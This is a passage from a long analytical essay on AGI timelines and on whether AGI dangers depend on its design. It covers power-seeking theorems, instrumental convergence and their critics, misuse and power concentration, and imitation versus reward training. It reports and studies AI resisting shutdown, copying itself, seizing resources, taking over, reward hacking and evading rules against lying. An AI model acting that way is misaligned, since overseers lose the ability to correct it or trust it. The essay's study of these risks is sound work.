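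The sceptic's figures still depend on Alexander's formula. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if current progress fizzles. The commenter went even that high mainly because a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime now costs roughly $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years, so researchers can afford to try many ideas at that scale. Using 20% instead of 53% lowers the sceptic's probability of AGI by 2036 from 55% to 26%.

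### What experts expect

Many researchers would choose a low value for *p*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about scaling, though, so someone could agree with the majority and still expect LLMs with better memory and continual learning to reach AGI. The answers also predate what LLMs achieved in 2026.

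Forecasts of the date differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The experts' two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute's definition is demanding because the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

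In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the first general AI system for October 2032. Both questions use easier tests than the institute's. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, relies more on measured trends. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

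None of these forecasts separates the routes, so a date of 2050 could come from someone who expects LLMs to improve slowly or from someone who expects a long wait for their replacement. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to be sure when AI will transform the world. If he is right, we would expect forecasts to vary widely.

### Whether LLMs stalled in 2026

A stall would be evidence that developers need a new route soon. The measurements from 2026 don't show one.

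METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at just over three and a half hours. In its May update, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch reports for the period since September 2024.

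ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, tests something closer to what sceptics say LLMs lack. Around the test's release in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5% for leading models. By September, it reported a score of 62.7% under its standard conditions in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Alexander describes a Wharton team that predicted a stall too early. The team fitted curves to METR's data early in 2026 and predicted that progress would flatten, but the next model was well above their curve.

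The evidence is weakest for research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a limit, but they are consistent with the view that LLMs will keep improving at most things and still lack something that AGI needs.

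Byrnes now describes his position in roughly those terms. In a 2026 interview with Liron, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said he had stopped predicting that LLMs would "plateau". He observed that chess engines keep getting better at chess, and nobody thinks that makes them general. He admitted he was somewhat surprised by how much LLMs can do, but he still expects them to struggle more the further a task is from anything in their training data. This clarification is reasonable, but it makes his view harder to test, because no amount of progress on familiar work would count against it.

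### How much warning there would be

AGI could arrive late and still come with little warning. Byrnes thinks it is probably roughly 5 to 25 years away, counting from 2025, but that the world may get almost no notice when it comes. He won't rule out 2030, because it took only five years to get from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Clever people can also work on a problem for a long time without solving it, so he won't rule out 2050 either.

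He measures the warning time from when a new paradigm, which until then seems irrelevant to AGI, first does something impressive that LLMs can't, such as useful research or profitable intellectual work. He expects getting from there to superintelligence to take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, and at most two years of elapsed time. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of research in those two years. At the lower limit, a single training run goes from the first impressive result to superintelligence within a week. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, getting LLMs across the same gap takes millions of person-years of research.

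Byrnes's main reason is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. People invented farming, computers and rockets with essentially the same brain design. Once researchers understand that core, he expects each new ability to take little extra work. If they get stuck on a detail, one of some 100,000 neuroscience papers may already describe how the brain handles it.

He also thinks a brain-like system would be unimpressive for most of its development. LLMs became useful early because they could draw on human text. A system that had to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with Go and chess, would spend a long time below human level, and few people would notice it while LLMs did everything better. He argues that anything that might block its path to superintelligence would already have stopped it from becoming useful. Once it was useful, its developers could run it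 faster, enlarge it and copy it.

He expects little or no deployment during those final two years. The system would need so little computing power that its developers wouldn't have to sell a product to pay for more. Engineers would achieve more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers. Developers might also hold it back because they were worried about safety or still finding out what it could do. He thinks deliberate caution might slow things by months, but not years.

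### The case for a slower takeoff

In the most detailed reply, a commenter whom others in the thread call Ryan expects researchers to build weaker versions of any new paradigm first, and probably to combine them with LLMs, which would make progress look more continuous. He also expects these early versions to need very large computers. He argues that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence cheaply, someone would use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research. He thinks governments and competitors would have a decent chance of noticing.

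Ryan doesn't accept that a simple core implies fast development. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet researchers took many years to get from that core to today's systems. He also disputes the comparison with games. Computers took many years to pass through the range of human ability at chess and Go, and he estimates that even AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

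Another commenter argued that because natural selection works by small steps, the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own. If there are 20 of them, researchers might find a few, build a weak or very expensive AGI, and need years to find the rest. Someone else replied that this depends on the order of discovery. A steam engine developed from cruder engines that worked, but a person who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

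Byrnes answers that a half-finished system would do nothing LLMs can't, so his two-year period wouldn't have started. He compares the new paradigm to AlphaGo and LLMs to the weaker Go programs that came before it. Ryan points out that this comparison fits his own view better than Byrnes's. It suggests that LLMs will first automate a large share of human work, and that a new method using vast computing resources will then overtake the best people over a year or two. That would be fast, but it would hardly be the sudden arrival in an unprepared world that Byrnes describes.

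Neither side has much direct evidence, because the system in question doesn't exist. Byrnes's low figure depends on his guesses that the core is simple, that partial versions are useless, and that adding LLMs to them doesn't help. If any one of these is wrong, the warning gets longer. His narrower claim that public attention would come late is more persuasive, since LLMs have raised the standard a new method must meet before anyone outside the field cares.

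LLMs might also discover the next paradigm themselves, which would make the change of route one more step in a process people were already watching. Byrnes doubts this, and expects LLMs to help researchers the way programming libraries and search engines do. That comparison looks weaker than it did in 2025. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic produced this figure itself, using its own models to make the ratings. Most of that work presumably improves LLMs, which is easier than finding a paradigm to replace them.

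Byrnes adds that he wouldn't much care if LLMs did find it, because the new system would be just as dangerous. But it would affect the warning time, because governments would already have years of experience with AI that does research, and might have rules and safeguards in place. They could still have very little time to learn how the new system differed from the AI they knew.

If Byrnes is right, there would be few clues before the two years began. He compares the next paradigm at that stage to probabilistic programming today, a branch of AI with some enthusiasts, a few niche products and very little public attention.

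## Dangers that follow from capability, whatever the design

The same-danger claim is that if developers build AGI, its main dangers will come from what it can do, and its design will hardly matter. Bengio makes almost the same claim in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, writing that how an AI gets its abilities "does not change the existence of the risk". But he also says that an AI's capabilities and intentions matter most, and its intentions could well depend on how engineers built it.

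Anyone who defends the same-danger claim therefore has to argue either that highly capable systems tend towards dangerous behaviour whatever their design, or that some of the dangers don't require the system to have bad intentions.

### Intelligence and good goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis: in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant mind could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If the thesis is true, high intelligence would not guarantee that a machine works out what is right and acts on it, as some people hope it will.

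Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which leaves out moral insight. So someone who believes that a perfectly rational being would see that cruelty is wrong can still accept the thesis, because a machine could plan superbly and lack that insight. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. His preference may be irrational, but he could still plan the rest of his week extremely well.

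The thesis covers every design because it is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show which minds developers are likely to build. Bostrom says in a footnote that he is claiming only logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might be hard in practice. The thesis refutes the idea that intelligence alone makes an AI safe, but some routes could still produce good goals far more reliably than others.

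Bostrom names three ways to predict how a superintelligence would behave, and two of them depend on how people made it. If its designers knew how to give it a particular goal, it will probably pursue that goal. If engineers copied it from a human brain, it may keep that person's motives. When nobody knows its final goals, Bostrom suggests predicting that it will pursue things that would help with almost any goal. Only this last method could support the claim that the danger is the same whatever the design.

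### Drives that almost any goal would produce

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already tried it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claims there that certain drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". By a drive he means a tendency that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
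2. It can predict the effects of its actions, including effects on itself.
3. Whatever the goal, the system will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping the same goal, improving itself and acquiring resources.
4. Unless its designers prevent it, the system will therefore try to do these things.

In a talk to AI researchers that year, Omohundro used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would resist being switched off, because it could then no longer play. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, transcript). It would also protect its goal from being changed, just as a machine that loves books would resist being rewritten to burn them, because burning books goes against what it now values.

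Omohundro told his audience that he didn't care whether engineers built an intelligent system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. But he had just defined such a system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by acting in the world. His argument therefore covers only designs that pursue goals, and its first step is true by definition.

Ordinary chess programs show why this matters. They have a goal only in the sense that they search possible moves for ones that win. More computing power makes them better at chess without giving them any drives outside the game. The best can beat any human, but they do nothing to protect their power supply. Omohundro's robot differs because its goal concerns the world, and its model of the world includes an off switch.

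An AGI would need to know about off switches too, since it couldn't do most people's jobs without a good understanding of the world. But a system could explain in detail how someone might shut it down without having any goal that the shutdown would frustrate. Some researchers hope to build highly capable systems of that kind, while Byrnes argues that every route to superintelligence requires searching for actions that bring about chosen consequences. Companies have a strong reason to build systems that pursue goals, because customers will pay for an assistant that finishes a job without supervision. Bengio points out that goal-driven AI systems already exist.

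Omohundro also gives a reason why a system with inconsistent preferences might correct them. Suppose it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, using energy without improving its situation. He expects a self-improving system to remove such inconsistencies until it behaves like the rational agent in economics textbooks. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies may have little reason to spend effort fixing them.

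Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is more cautious than Omohundro's. He says that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a machine that only had to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check its count again, if it gave up nothing by doing so. But an agent that lacks the technology to acquire resources easily, or that faces equally powerful rivals, may not find the effort worthwhile. If he is right, these aims become more dangerous as capability grows, and the same-danger claim depends partly on this.

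### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Omohundro and Bostrom argue informally, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a numerical reward in each. They ask what the best possible behaviour looks like for most of the possible ways to assign those rewards.

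A small example shows how the proof works. If an agent goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it enters a room where it can choose one of three permanent outcomes, A, B or C. The agent cares only about where it ends up. Counting shutdown, there are four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank them.

| Ending ranked first | Number of rankings | Best move at the fork |
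|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Right |
| B | 6 | Right |
| C | 6 | Right |
| Shutdown | 6 | Left |

Going right is best for 18 of the 24 rankings because shutdown is only one of four endings, and another ending comes first in most rankings. This result doesn't depend on the agent fearing shutdown or valuing its own survival.

The proof pairs each ranking that favours left with one that favours right. If a ranking has shutdown at the top, swapping shutdown with A makes going right best. Different rankings remain different after the swap, so at least as many rankings favour right as left. Swapping shutdown with B or C also works here, so three times as many rankings favour right. Turner and colleagues prove in general that if one branch contains a copy of all the options on the other, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the branch with more options.

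They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to get what it might want from there:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*. *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from there onwards. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each later step counts compared with the one before. The average is over possible rewards. If each ending has a random reward between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, and the room has a power of 3/4 because the best of three random draws averages 3/4.

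An agent leans towards keeping its options open only if its goal extends into the future. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it just compares the reward for being in the room with the reward for being off. Half of all rankings put the room higher, and half put being off higher.

Turner and colleagues also apply their result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. They keep the rules of movement but consider all possible rewards, not just the game's score. For most of these rewards, the best strategy is to avoid an early death, because a living player can reach thousands of endings, while a dead one can reach only the "game over" screen.

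The proof applies to any agent that behaves optimally for some reward, whether it is an LLM, a brain-like AGI or a machine that nobody has thought of. That makes it the best mathematical support for the same-danger claim, but optimal behaviour is a demanding condition.

### What the theorem leaves out

Trained AI systems aren't optimal agents. They pick up habits, some useful and some odd, and may never discover the plan that would earn them the most reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but expect their main conclusions to carry over to such systems. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár partly showed this in 2023. They proved that a trained agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation, but they still had to assume that it learns a goal at random from all those consistent with its rewards in training.

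The assumption that goals are chosen at random is the bigger problem. Counting rankings tells us what to expect only if each ranking is about equally likely, and developers don't pick goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with the choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder as options means that most rearrangements of the values favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

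Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful behaviour. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how well people can train AI, and the theorem doesn't support it.

The philosopher Thorstad has another objection, which the fork example illustrates well. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a closed world he calls Dreamland, where the agent can do five harmless things, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. Five of the eight endings are now on the left, so going left is best for five-eighths of all rankings. If counting endings is a good guide to behaviour, engineers can make AI safe by adding harmless endings. But counting was never a good guide if a clever agent would treat all five as much the same as being off.

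A defender of the theorem could reply that useful AI systems will have goals about the outside world. If a system's goal is to cure patients, all Dreamland activities would be equally good for that goal, because none of them cures anyone, but what happens outside would matter a great deal. I think this reply succeeds, but it replaces the random goals with an assumption about what the goals are about.

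J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" uses decision theory to examine Bostrom's thesis and reaches a similar conclusion. Gallow finds that even randomly chosen desires produce only some biases, including one towards choices that leave more options for later. This bias doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its options open, let alone keep as many as possible. Thorstad reports that Gallow also says disempowering people might remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

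*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without relying on random goals. It derives the direction of the incentive from premises about a system's persistence, so the result doesn't depend on how goals are distributed. But it concedes that the result is "an incentive, not a prediction", because we can't predict what the system will do from the incentive's direction without knowing its size.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he doubts that the claim predicts much, because people often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power until they know what the agent wants. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, it is more predictive for the systems that worry researchers most than for those they can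 study now.

### From staying on to taking over

Even a system that resists shutdown need not try to take over the world. Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Power would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

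Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that values several things might likewise accept shutdown rather than harm anyone. The theorem supports the first claim and, if its assumptions hold, gives some support to the second. The third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, needs an argument about how the system would weigh power against everything else it values.

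Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't claim to have proved, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else. Bostrom's argument goes further because he imagines a system whose only goal is to produce digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for years while that produced more digits, then destroy them once that would produce more. This follows for a system with one goal and no moral constraints, but how likely developers are to build one remains an open question.

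Thorstad argues that systems trained on vast amounts of human text are unlikely to misunderstand us as badly as the superintelligence in a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused for the right reasons.

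One model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do during months of unsupervised work. A system can also understand a rule and still break it. But Thorstad has a point that Russell's machine would have to disregard something almost any reader of the instruction would understand.

Thorstad's reassurance also depends on the route to AGI. GPT-4o learned what people mean by "cure cancer" from human text. A system that starts without any human examples, like the one Ineffable plans, would have to learn this another way. Thorstad says that whether arguments about power-seeking succeed may depend heavily on assumptions about a system's architecture. The most prominent recent critic of those arguments has therefore given a reason to reject the claim that the danger is the same whatever the route, at least for takeover.

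### Dangers from an obedient system

Other dangers don't depend on the AI having goals of its own. An aligned system is only as safe as the intentions of its developers and users. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks readers to imagine an obedient superintelligence working for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. He argues that the main question is how much power a system confers, and that it matters much less whether an operator or the system itself gets that power.

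Better control can even make misuse worse, because a system that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a criminal than one that ignores them or makes mistakes. Developers can train a system to refuse harmful requests, but it then follows the developers' instructions over the user's, so whoever controls the training could still misuse it.

That problem is greatest when the person in control is already powerful. Rulers and executives have always depended on officials, engineers and analysts, who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order. AGI could do much of the work these people do. Bengio argues that even if researchers knew how to control a superintelligence, the world would still lack the political institutions to stop one person, company or government from abusing it.

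AGI could also put many people out of work, since employers will have a reason to use it wherever it costs less than a salary. At hypothetical prices of $10 and $1,000 an hour, it would compete with most office workers in rich countries at the lower price and very few at the higher. An LLM and a brain-like AGI that cost the same to run would threaten jobs equally, even if both were perfectly obedient.

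### Nielsen's argument about dangerous knowledge

Nielsen (2026) supports the same-danger claim in *Which Future?* by arguing that the danger lies partly in what there is to discover. The argument begins with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would be inert. Although they were outstanding scientists, they missed a deadly possibility that was already there.

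He argues that deep understanding of the world gives people more control over it, which they can use to help or to harm, and that they often can't get one ability without the other. On his account, a superintelligence would greatly speed up discovery, including the discovery of threats nobody suspects. But defences often need laws, new buildings or international agreements, which take years. So an AI that did exactly what its users asked could still reveal dangerous knowledge faster than societies could prepare for it.

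One of his examples is quantum mechanics, which helped produce modern electronics and much of molecular biology but also underpinned nuclear weapons. It is hard to see how physicists could have developed it for electronics and biology while staying ignorant of its use in weapons.

Nielsen doubts that safeguards inside an AI system can solve this. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 128,000 genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The model therefore performs very poorly when asked for a human virus, but its developers warn that further training might undo the protection. Researchers also have good reasons to want the missing knowledge, since gene therapies use modified viruses. Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI to making "safe" matches. Societies control fire mainly through building materials, alarms and inspections, and he thinks they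 will have to protect themselves from dangerous discoveries in a similar way.

Nielsen also applies the argument to brain-computer interfaces and whole brain emulation, which could speed up the race for powerful technology even if everyone involved remained human in character. He sees an AI that escapes human control as only a special case of too much destructive power in one place.

How bad this would be depends on whether there are any "recipes for ruin", Nielsen's term for simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. He thinks people will probably find some if science continues under present institutions, but admits he is relying heavily on intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists find the idea more plausible than economists do because they have a stronger sense of what might still be discovered about matter. He also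 notes that anyone who could describe such a recipe in detail would have good reason not to publish it.

A sceptic can also question how fast discovery would become, because much of science consists of waiting for experiments. Even a vast number of brilliant AIs couldn't finish a ten-year clinical trial in a week. Nielsen expects superintelligence to remove many of these delays but run into new ones. His argument requires only that discovery become faster than defence.

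I think Nielsen goes too far when he calls a powerful and stably aligned AI "an oxymoron". An aligned system could discover something dangerous, tell only the people who need to know, and help them prepare a defence. Nielsen would answer that somebody else will build a system with fewer safeguards. Whether that happens depends on how many people can afford to build one, which varies between routes to AGI. If only four companies can train an AGI, they might agree to keep a dangerous discovery secret, but if tens of thousands of groups can, as Byrnes expects for brain-like AGI, somebody will almost certainly release it.

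### Which dangers need what

Several dangers of AGI require only that it exists and that people use it in certain ways. Others arise only if the AGI pursues goals. Some of these also require it to have particular goals, which depend on how developers trained it.

| Danger | What it needs besides high capability | How the route could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous discoveries | Someone who uses them before defences are ready | Cost, and so the number of groups that can build an AGI |
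| Misuse | A user with harmful aims and access to the system | Cost, and how easily users can remove safeguards |
| Concentration of power | A few people in control of the best systems | Cost, with expensive systems favouring large companies and states |
| Loss of work | Running costs below wages | Running costs |
| Resistance to shutdown | Goals about the future, and means to resist | Whether the system pursues goals at all |
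| Seizure of resources | The same, with too little concern for the owners | Whether it pursues goals, and what else it values |
| Takeover | Goals that outweigh its concern for people, and means to overpower them | Which goals it learns |
| Pursuit of the wrong goal after release | Training in which the wrong goal also earned high reward | What developers reward, and how varied the training is |

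The claim that the danger is the same whatever the design holds up well for the first four rows. The route still affects who can build AGI and what it costs, and can make one of these dangers worse while easing another. A very expensive AGI would make concentration of power more likely, while a cheap one would make misuse more likely. But no architecture would make powerful knowledge harmless or keep a cheap substitute for human work from competing with people.

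Resistance to shutdown follows from capability only in systems that pursue goals extending into the future. Most commercially useful AGIs may well pursue such goals, and higher capability would then give them more ways to resist. Omohundro's definition of intelligence makes this condition easy to overlook because it includes only systems that already have goals.

Whether an AI takes over or pursues the wrong goals depends on more than how capable it is. Thorstad describes an experiment in which developers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to pursue keys for their own sake, and in a new setting with plenty of keys, it collected them instead of opening chests. The developers had rewarded the right result, but collecting keys had worked just as well during training.

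## Learning by imitation and learning by reward

The agent that collected keys instead of opening chests had learned only from reward. An LLM learns from human text first, and Byrnes thinks this is the main reason today's LLMs mostly behave decently. He expects them to be replaced by AI that learns much as that agent did but is far more capable.

### How predicting text produces human-like conduct

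The first stage of making an LLM, called pretraining, is a guessing exercise. The network receives a passage of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then compares this guess with the real next token and calculates a penalty:

penalty = −log(probability given to the real token)

It adjusts the network slightly to make the penalty smaller, then repeats the exercise on an enormous amount of text.

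Suppose people in this text apologise 70% of the time when they receive a complaint. If the network assigns probability *p* to an apology, its average penalty is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 0.7. To generate text, developers pick a token at random according to the network's probabilities, add it to the passage and repeat. The network then apologises about as often as people do, even though nobody has rewarded it for politeness.

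In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes calls pretraining "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says nothing like it happens in people. A person listening to a sentence predicts sounds, but speaking it requires commands to the throat and mouth, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. People imitate when they want to, so you may try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and avoid it if someone you despise does. A pretrained network reproduces both people's behaviour because its imitation doesn't depend on wanting to be like them.

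When people are kind, they are usually not preparing to betray anyone. Byrnes thinks we can draw the same conclusion about kind words from an LLM that learned mainly by imitation. He cautions that the training text includes a lot of fiction, and that a network may not respond to new situations as a person would. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, threatened some of its users in 2023.

### How reward finds its own methods

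In mathematics and programming, developers often reward an LLM when a program confirms that its answer is correct. One common method has the model write several answers to the same problem and gives each a score called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two answers out of eight pass the check and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two that passed have advantages of about +1.7, and the other six have advantages of about −0.6. The calculation doesn't depend on how an answer passed, so if one solved the problem and the other fooled the checker, training reinforces both equally.

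Researchers call the second kind of success reward hacking. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent trying to score highly would also finish the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats. It never finished, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Anyone who had watched people play would have known that the aim was to win the race, but the agent learned only from the score.

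### Byrnes's either-or

Byrnes gives his full argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He asks how an AI could find the actions needed for something difficult, such as running a company for years, when random actions would almost certainly fail. He thinks only two methods work in practice. The AI can imitate skilled people, or it can use what he calls consequentialism, which means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them.

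He argues that the second method makes a system ruthless unless its developers prevent it, because the search considers any action that works. Given a goal such as "it's good if the human is happy", the system searches for whatever makes that outcome most likely, which might include drugging the human. Similarly, it treats a rule against lying as a rule against getting caught.

Knowing a lot about people wouldn't by itself make an AGI care about them. Byrnes imagines someone with no social instincts watching a man queue for ice cream. The watcher learns what the man wants and how queues work, but doesn't start to care whether he gets his ice cream. Byrnes says most people do care about others because evolution gave us instincts that make other people's feelings matter to us. A brain-like AGI would need something similar in its reward function, the code that decides what counts as success.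 Byrnes is trying to work out how to write that code, and says nobody knows yet.

This leads him to two possible futures:

- LLMs continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation. They never get far beyond what people have already written, so they never become superintelligent. Someone eventually builds a different kind of AI that does, using consequentialism.
- Someone finds a way for LLMs to go far beyond human text. Byrnes thinks the only way to do this is to give them the full power of consequentialism.

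He expects ruthless superintelligence in both cases unless someone invents a way to prevent it. He thinks the first case is more likely but says it "hardly matters" which one happens. So a person can agree with him that today's LLMs are fairly nice without being reassured about superintelligence.

### How much ability now comes from reward

In 2025, Byrnes attributed 99% of LLMs' abilities to imitation. He illustrated this with made-up numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained network might produce the proof with a probability of 10^−50. Pretraining would raise this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and training on checkable problems to 30%. Pretraining accounts for 156 of the 164 doublings in probability, or 95%.

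But a user would care most about the increase from 0.1% to 30%, because it turns a system that almost never works into one that often does. An AI's abilities and conduct may also have different sources. An accountant's education explains most of what she can do, but her bonus scheme may explain whether she falsifies the accounts.

Recent experiments on small models mostly support Byrnes on abilities. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 120 problems from an American mathematics competition before and after reward training. Training raised its success rate from 10% to 19%. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the original model begin with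 "Alright", as the trained one usually did, recovered 35%.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that another small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The model solved all 29 even before this training when it was given 64 attempts at each. Reward training had made it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

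However, a few changed tokens can have large effects. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the changed tokens made the original model's answers almost twice as long, because everything it wrote afterwards built on them. Repeated selection can also lead far from where it started. For example, dog breeders got from wolves to dachshunds just by repeatedly choosing among the puppies they had.

Longer reward training sometimes seems to add new abilities. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how LLMs work, describes an experiment in which models trained for a long time with periodic resets found strategies that the original model lacked. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the effect depends on how close the model already is to solving a task. Reward mainly makes a model more consistent at tasks it already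 often solves, but it may produce new abilities when the task is at the edge of the model's competence.

Nobody has published a comparable measurement for the largest commercial models, whose later stages of training have begun to use more compute than pretraining. Byrnes replied in 2025 that most of that compute goes into generating answers, with relatively few changes to the network. But he also said his rule might stop being true if reward training grew enough, and that people should then worry more about LLMs deceiving them. So the 99% figure was a reasonable guess about the LLMs of early 2025 but is less reliable for those of late 2026.

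### Whether imitation can go beyond its examples

A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay objected that people invented writing, so a perfect imitator of people should be able to invent things too. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of LLMs are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Human societies in a similar position developed science and industry without anyone giving them new training data, and he thinks today's LLMs couldn't do the same.

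The LLMs would need a way to decide which of their new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he expects that errors would build up until the project failed. He argues that the only method that could work for so long is to select ideas by their consequences. As the centuries passed, what the LLMs had learned from human text would matter less and less.

He also distinguishes between imitating what someone knows and imitating how they learn. An LLM that read the diaries of 1,000 people studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn the subject and all the usual beginners' mistakes. He doesn't think it would learn how to make sense of an entirely new subject.

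The commenter wasn't persuaded that this is a limit of imitation. They suggested that competent adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent a great deal if they took obsessive notes, and that LLMs with similar notes might do the same. Such people would choose ideas by their consequences, but their social instincts would stop them from being ruthless. Perhaps an LLM could imitate that combination.

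A further problem with Byrnes's answer is that a system can keep ideas that work without having goals outside its work. A mathematical LLM could make progress by keeping the proofs that a checking program accepts, without any plans for the world. But it is hard to see how that method could teach an AI to run a company, because no program can check a business strategy the way it can check a proof. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest for long projects in the outside world and weakest for mathematics, where LLMs might go well beyond human examples while still having fairly narrow goals.

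### Whether human-like goals would survive reward training

Even if LLMs come to rely on learning from the consequences of their actions, their training would still start with human text. An optimist can argue that they would therefore keep human-like goals, just as a person can plan ruthlessly in a chess game and still love their children.

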